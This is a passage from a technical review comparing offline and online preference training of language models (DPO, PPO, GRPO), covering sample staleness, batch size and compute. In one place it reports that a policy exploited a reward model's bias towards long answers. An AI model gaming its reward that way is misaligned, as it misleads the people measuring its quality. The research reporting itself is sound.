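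Teams with few annotators will care most about comparisons that use equal numbers of labelled pairs, while teams with few GPUs will care most about equal computation. Matching gradient steps shows how much the policy learns from each update but doesn't account for the resources used to produce the data. Matching KL divergence, as in the experiments with a simulated rater, compares policies that have moved equally far from the reference policy, but it doesn't account for resources either.

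### Fresh samples and reused samples

A run can train on old samples in two ways. It can generate a large batch and train on it over many updates, so the policy has changed by the time it reaches the last responses. It can also take several gradient steps on the same responses, which reduces the number it has to generate. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied the two separately in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*.

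The experiments began with a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly, so there are no reward model errors. The starting policy rarely chose the best tokens in one version and often chose them in the other. For the same total number of samples, small batches from recent policies worked better than large batches in both versions. Training on samples from older policies did much less harm when the starting policy already favoured good tokens.

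In the next three tasks, language models learned to write responses of a certain length, using reward models fitted to preference pairs. The first task rewards short responses, and the starting policy rarely writes very short ones. The second rewards responses close to the dataset's average length of 203, which the policy already tends to write. The third also rewards short responses, but 95% of its preference data consist of responses cut very short, so the data overlap little with the policy's responses.

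PPO updated on 64 responses at a time, taken from batches of 64 to 256. With batches of 256, the last update in each batch used responses that were three updates old. This delay slowed learning on both short-response tasks, especially the one with skewed data, but made no clear difference on the average-length task. Two other online methods, REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR), showed similar patterns. REINFORCE is a simple policy gradient method, while RWR trains the policy to imitate its own responses, giving more weight to those that score well. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm prompts, stale samples lowered the true reward for both methods.

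Reusing responses for several updates did less harm. On the first short-response task, PPO did about as well with eight updates on each response as with one, so two runs with the same number of gradient steps could perform similarly even if one generated eight times as many responses. A best-of-N method, which imitates the highest-scoring samples, improved with two updates instead of one but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that PPO's clipping stops old responses from contributing once the policy has moved away from them, whereas imitating them keeps pulling the policy back towards the version that generated them.

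They also compared losses that lower the probability of bad responses, such as DPO's, with losses that only train the model to imitate good ones. Offline DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the preferred responses on both short-response tasks and on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. The two performed alike on the average-length task. Like fresh sampling, lowering the probability of bad responses helped most when the starting policy seldom produced the best responses.

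The two ingredients also worked well together. Tajwar and colleagues recorded the final response length, where shorter is better, and the time each run took to converge:

| | First short-response task: length | Hours | Skewed task: length | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 0.12 |
| On-policy DPO | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 4.8 | 15.8 | 7.3 |
| On-policy RWR | 65.5 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |

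On the first task, offline and on-policy DPO ended at the same length, but on-policy DPO reached it in less than a third of the time. On the skewed task, offline DPO stopped improving earlier and at a worse length than on-policy DPO, but the size of the gap is uncertain because offline DPO's results varied so much (a spread of 14 around the average of 11.8). PPO did worse than offline DPO on the first task and no better on the skewed one, so fresh samples alone were not enough to beat offline DPO.

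The paper's theory concerns how fast a loss can move probability between responses. Imitating good responses minimises the KL divergence of the best policy from the current one, known as the forward KL, while on-policy reinforcement learning minimises the reverse. Take two responses that the policy now writes with equal probability $p$, and that the best policy would write with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log of their probability ratio by

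$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_1 - q_2), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p\,\log\frac{q_1}{q_2}$$

With $p = 0.4$, $q_1 = 0.5$ and $q_2 = 0.01$, the forward step is $0.49\eta$ and the reverse step is $1.56\eta$, so on-policy learning separates the two responses about three times as fast. But with $p = 0.01$, the reverse step shrinks to $0.04\eta$. The formula explains why on-policy learning moves quickly among responses the policy already produces often, but not how it reaches rare ones. In the length tasks, it probably reaches them gradually, because every batch contains some responses shorter than average.

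### How old a sample can be

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested much longer delays. They trained Pythia policies with 410 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger gold model to label the preference data and judge the results. Every run took 256 steps on mini-batches of 512, or about 130,000 samples. The runs differed only in how many mini-batches of responses the policy generated at a time, from 1 to 64. With 64, the policy generated new responses four times during training, and the last responses in each round were 63 updates old when the policy trained on them.

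PPO's win rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of mini-batches, so one and two mini-batches gave similar results while 64 did much worse. But all the PPO runs lay on about the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Stale samples seemed to slow PPO's progress along that curve without changing it. Longer training might therefore recover some of the win rate lost at equal gradient steps, but the experiment did not test this.

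PPO did best when every sample was fresh, but it and RLOO lost much of their win rate as samples aged. Online DPO lost the least and was the only algorithm to learn a reasonable amount with 64 mini-batches. It also samples two responses per prompt, while the PPO and RLOO runs sampled one, so Noukhovitch and colleagues added a run with the best-of-2 loss, which also uses two responses but isn't contrastive. That run lost quality too, which suggests that online DPO tolerated old samples because of its contrastive loss rather than the second response. Whether PPO or online DPO does better depends on the age of the samples, which a comparison at a single setting would miss.

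Tang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite: shuffling an online run's pairs badly hurt the contrastive loss and hardly hurt best-of-2. Noukhovitch and colleagues' policies trained only on responses from their own recent past, whereas a policy in a shuffled run also trains on responses that a much better trained policy wrote. This could explain the conflicting results if a contrastive loss works better on responses the policy used to write than on responses it would not yet write, but neither study tested this.

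Old samples did less harm to larger policies. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained online DPO policies with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and at the largest size even the run with the oldest samples came close to the best result. Using a larger reward model did not reduce the harm. Shuffling had also done less harm to Tang and colleagues' larger policies, but those had trained for fewer steps, so Noukhovitch and colleagues' result is better evidence that policy size itself helps.

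Training on slightly stale responses has since become common for reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of doing this. In the default approach, which the developers of Qwen3 used, the policy generates a large batch of responses and is updated several times on it. In the other, the generator receives new weights after every update, even in the middle of a response. Both reached similar final performance, but the second needed less compute and worked best with a maximum delay of eight updates.

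Standard policy gradients work poorly with much longer delays, but how old samples can be depends partly on the algorithm. Many algorithms correct for staleness by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If 63 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 64 responses carry about as much information as 2.6 equally weighted ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in this effective sample size reliably predicts the rise in noise. Their method lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls, and it kept training stable with samples 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports an off-policy method that matches or beats GRPO on competition maths and code with fewer samples.

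Developers accept stale samples because they save time. Noukhovitch and colleagues had some GPUs generate responses while others trained on the previous batch. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a chatbot the same win rate as fully on-policy training, 57.2%, in 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes, against 52.2% after 218 minutes on-policy. (They call the second run 68% faster, but that figure is the increase in speed. The time saved was 41%, close to the chatbot's 38%.)

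Another experiment generated four responses per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and worst. The average reward gap within a pair doubled, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many steps. Both versions generated the same total number of responses, so the four-response version looks twice as efficient when compared by gradient steps but no more efficient when compared by responses generated. The shorter run also ended at a higher KL divergence.

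### From offline to online by degrees

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the freshness of the training responses from fully offline to fully online. A copy of the policy generates the responses, and the trainer replaces that copy with the current policy after every $s$ updates. With $s = 1$, training is fully online. In the offline run, the copy remains the starting policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Offline and online DPO therefore use responses from the same model at different stages of training, and the same labeller judges both.

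They trained separate policies for maths and chat. For maths, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair had a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst responses to 1,000 real user prompts.

| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
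| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on MATH-500 and by 30 on AlpacaEval 2. On maths, refreshing the generator every 100 updates removed the gap as well as refreshing it after every update did. On chat, refreshing it every 100 updates made training too unstable with the settings used. The chat runs had so few prompts that 32 steps covered all of them once.

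Offline DPO still improved on the starting model, with just over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500 and a little under half on both chat benchmarks. It would have looked successful if compared only with the starting model.

GRPO, which is closer to PPO, did no better than online DPO overall. It scored slightly lower on maths and AlpacaEval 2 but higher on Arena-Hard. GRPO learns from every response it generates, while DPO learns from a pair, so Lanchantin and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that used every correct and incorrect pairing, and got about the same results. The choice of loss made little difference on maths when the responses came from a reasonably recent version of the model.

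In some of the DPO runs, the trainer replaced the reference model whenever it refreshed the generator. Offline runs never do this, so freshness may not be the only difference between those runs and the offline ones. Replacing the reference model lets the policy drift further. On maths, keeping it fixed raised the risk that responses would shrink and rewards fall, so replacing it probably contributed to the online results. In the chat runs, the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards long answers, and Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by using a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints. The published error margins for maths come from sampling each policy 50 times and don't cover differences between training runs.

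### When stored responses teach more

Fresh responses come from the policy itself, so a weak policy produces weak ones. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared each policy's own responses with those stored in UltraFeedback. They used the same prompts for both and labelled every pair with PairRM, a small preference model. They trained each policy with two rounds of DPO, testing every combination of stored and own responses across the rounds. The scores are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

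| Policy | Before | Stored | Own | Stored, then stored | Stored, then own | Own, then stored | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
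| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Llama 3, already a capable chat model, learned more from its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did best with stored responses in the first round and its own in the second, finishing 14 points above the Zephyr run that used only the model's own responses. The three weakest policies always did better with stored responses, although many of the differences are too small to mean much individually.

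Sun and colleagues propose that a policy first needs diverse responses to learn what the labeller prefers, and later needs good ones. To predict which kind a policy needs, they used PairRM to compare its responses with the stored ones. At the start, Llama 3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's won 40%, and those of the other three models won between 22% and 35%. After one round of training on stored responses, Zephyr's responses won 66% and became the better training data for it. The prediction failed once in the main runs, when Zephyr's responses won 58% after a round of training on its own responses, but stored ones still helped it more in the next round.

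Another run separates the effect of on-policy data from the effect of better responses. After a first round on stored UltraFeedback responses, Zephyr trained on better responses written by Llama 3. Its length-corrected score rose by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 when it trained on its own responses and 3.0 when it trained on more of the stored ones. Without the length correction, the win rates were practically equal, at 37.0% with Llama 3's responses and 36.9% with Zephyr's own. Most of the apparent benefit of on-policy data in Zephyr's second round could therefore come from replacing the stored responses with better ones.

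In the first round, however, Llama's responses raised Zephyr's score by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored responses. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater diversity of UltraFeedback's responses, which come from many models. The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair may also differ more in quality, which would make each label easier to learn from. Either way, with the same prompts, labeller and loss, a team with a weak SFT model could conclude that offline data is better, while a team with a strong one could conclude that online data is better.

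### Equal batches for PPO and GRPO

Even the ranking of two online algorithms can reverse when the number of samples changes. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO using equal numbers of responses per update. Both use the same policy objective, but only PPO estimates the advantage with a value model, or critic.

The value model makes the gradient less noisy, but its errors can tilt the gradient in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues describe an estimator by its alignment $c$, which is how closely its average gradient points in the true direction, and its noise scale $\nu$. The expected agreement between a batch's gradient and the true one, measured as a cosine, is then roughly

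$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 64 responses per update, the formula gives 0.50 for PPO and 0.23 for GRPO. With 4,096, it gives 0.79 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO. A larger batch averages out the noise but can't correct the tilt. In simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure the true gradient, the formula predicted the measured values closely.

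The training runs followed the same pattern. On maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO tied or led with 1,024 or more. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

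Wei and colleagues also estimated the total GPU time, including the value model's. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the GPU time (91 hours against 342). At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO using 18 to 29% less GPU time. Spangher and colleagues' earlier finding that GRPO beat PPO could therefore depend on their batch sizes.

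Even with equal batch sizes, PPO and GRPO differed in other ways. At the largest batch size in maths, GRPO generated 16 responses to each problem while PPO generated one, so PPO trained on 16 times as many problems per update. PPO's value model also received the reference answer and a solution, which aren't available in ordinary preference training. All the rewards came from automatic checks, so the study does not show how a reward model's mistakes would affect either method.

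### Equal computation

None of the studies here matches total computation between offline and online training, so the size of the gap at equal compute remains unmeasured. The online runs by Ivison and colleagues and by Li used eight or nine times as much compute as offline DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues probably come closest to matching samples and compute. Their offline run used the same pipeline and also trained on responses generated by the starting policy, so a training step should take about the same compute in every DPO run. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on MATH-500 and 12 on Arena-Hard. But they picked the best checkpoint from each run without reporting the compute used to reach it. Tajwar and colleagues measured the time to convergence but didn't match it, and they did so only on small tasks with artificial rewards.

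More passes over the same pairs would probably not let offline DPO catch up with online DPO. A second pass added 2.5 points in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, much less than online DPO added, and Tajwar and colleagues' offline run on the skewed task had already stopped improving. Offline training could instead use the compute for a larger policy, or for more responses from the starting model, labeled by a reward model. These uses seem more promising, but no experiment described here tested them with the full compute budget of online training.

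*DDO-RM* argues that a fair test needs the same reward model, prompts and generation budget, which points towards the second option. The paper's own comparison with DPO, on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, does not meet this standard. It also reports only how accurately each method ranks stored pairs (56.0% against 52.4%) and does not test the responses either one produces.

Plain offline DPO generates no responses, so a generation budget hardly applies to it. An experimenter could still apply the standard by having the starting policy generate as many responses as the online run, labelling them with the same reward model and training on them offline. In the invented example, offline DPO would then train on the best and worst of 25 responses for each prompt, drawn from 1.6 million in total. It would use 3.7 million units of computation, the same as the most compute-intensive online run.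 The two runs would differ only in which version of the policy generated the responses.
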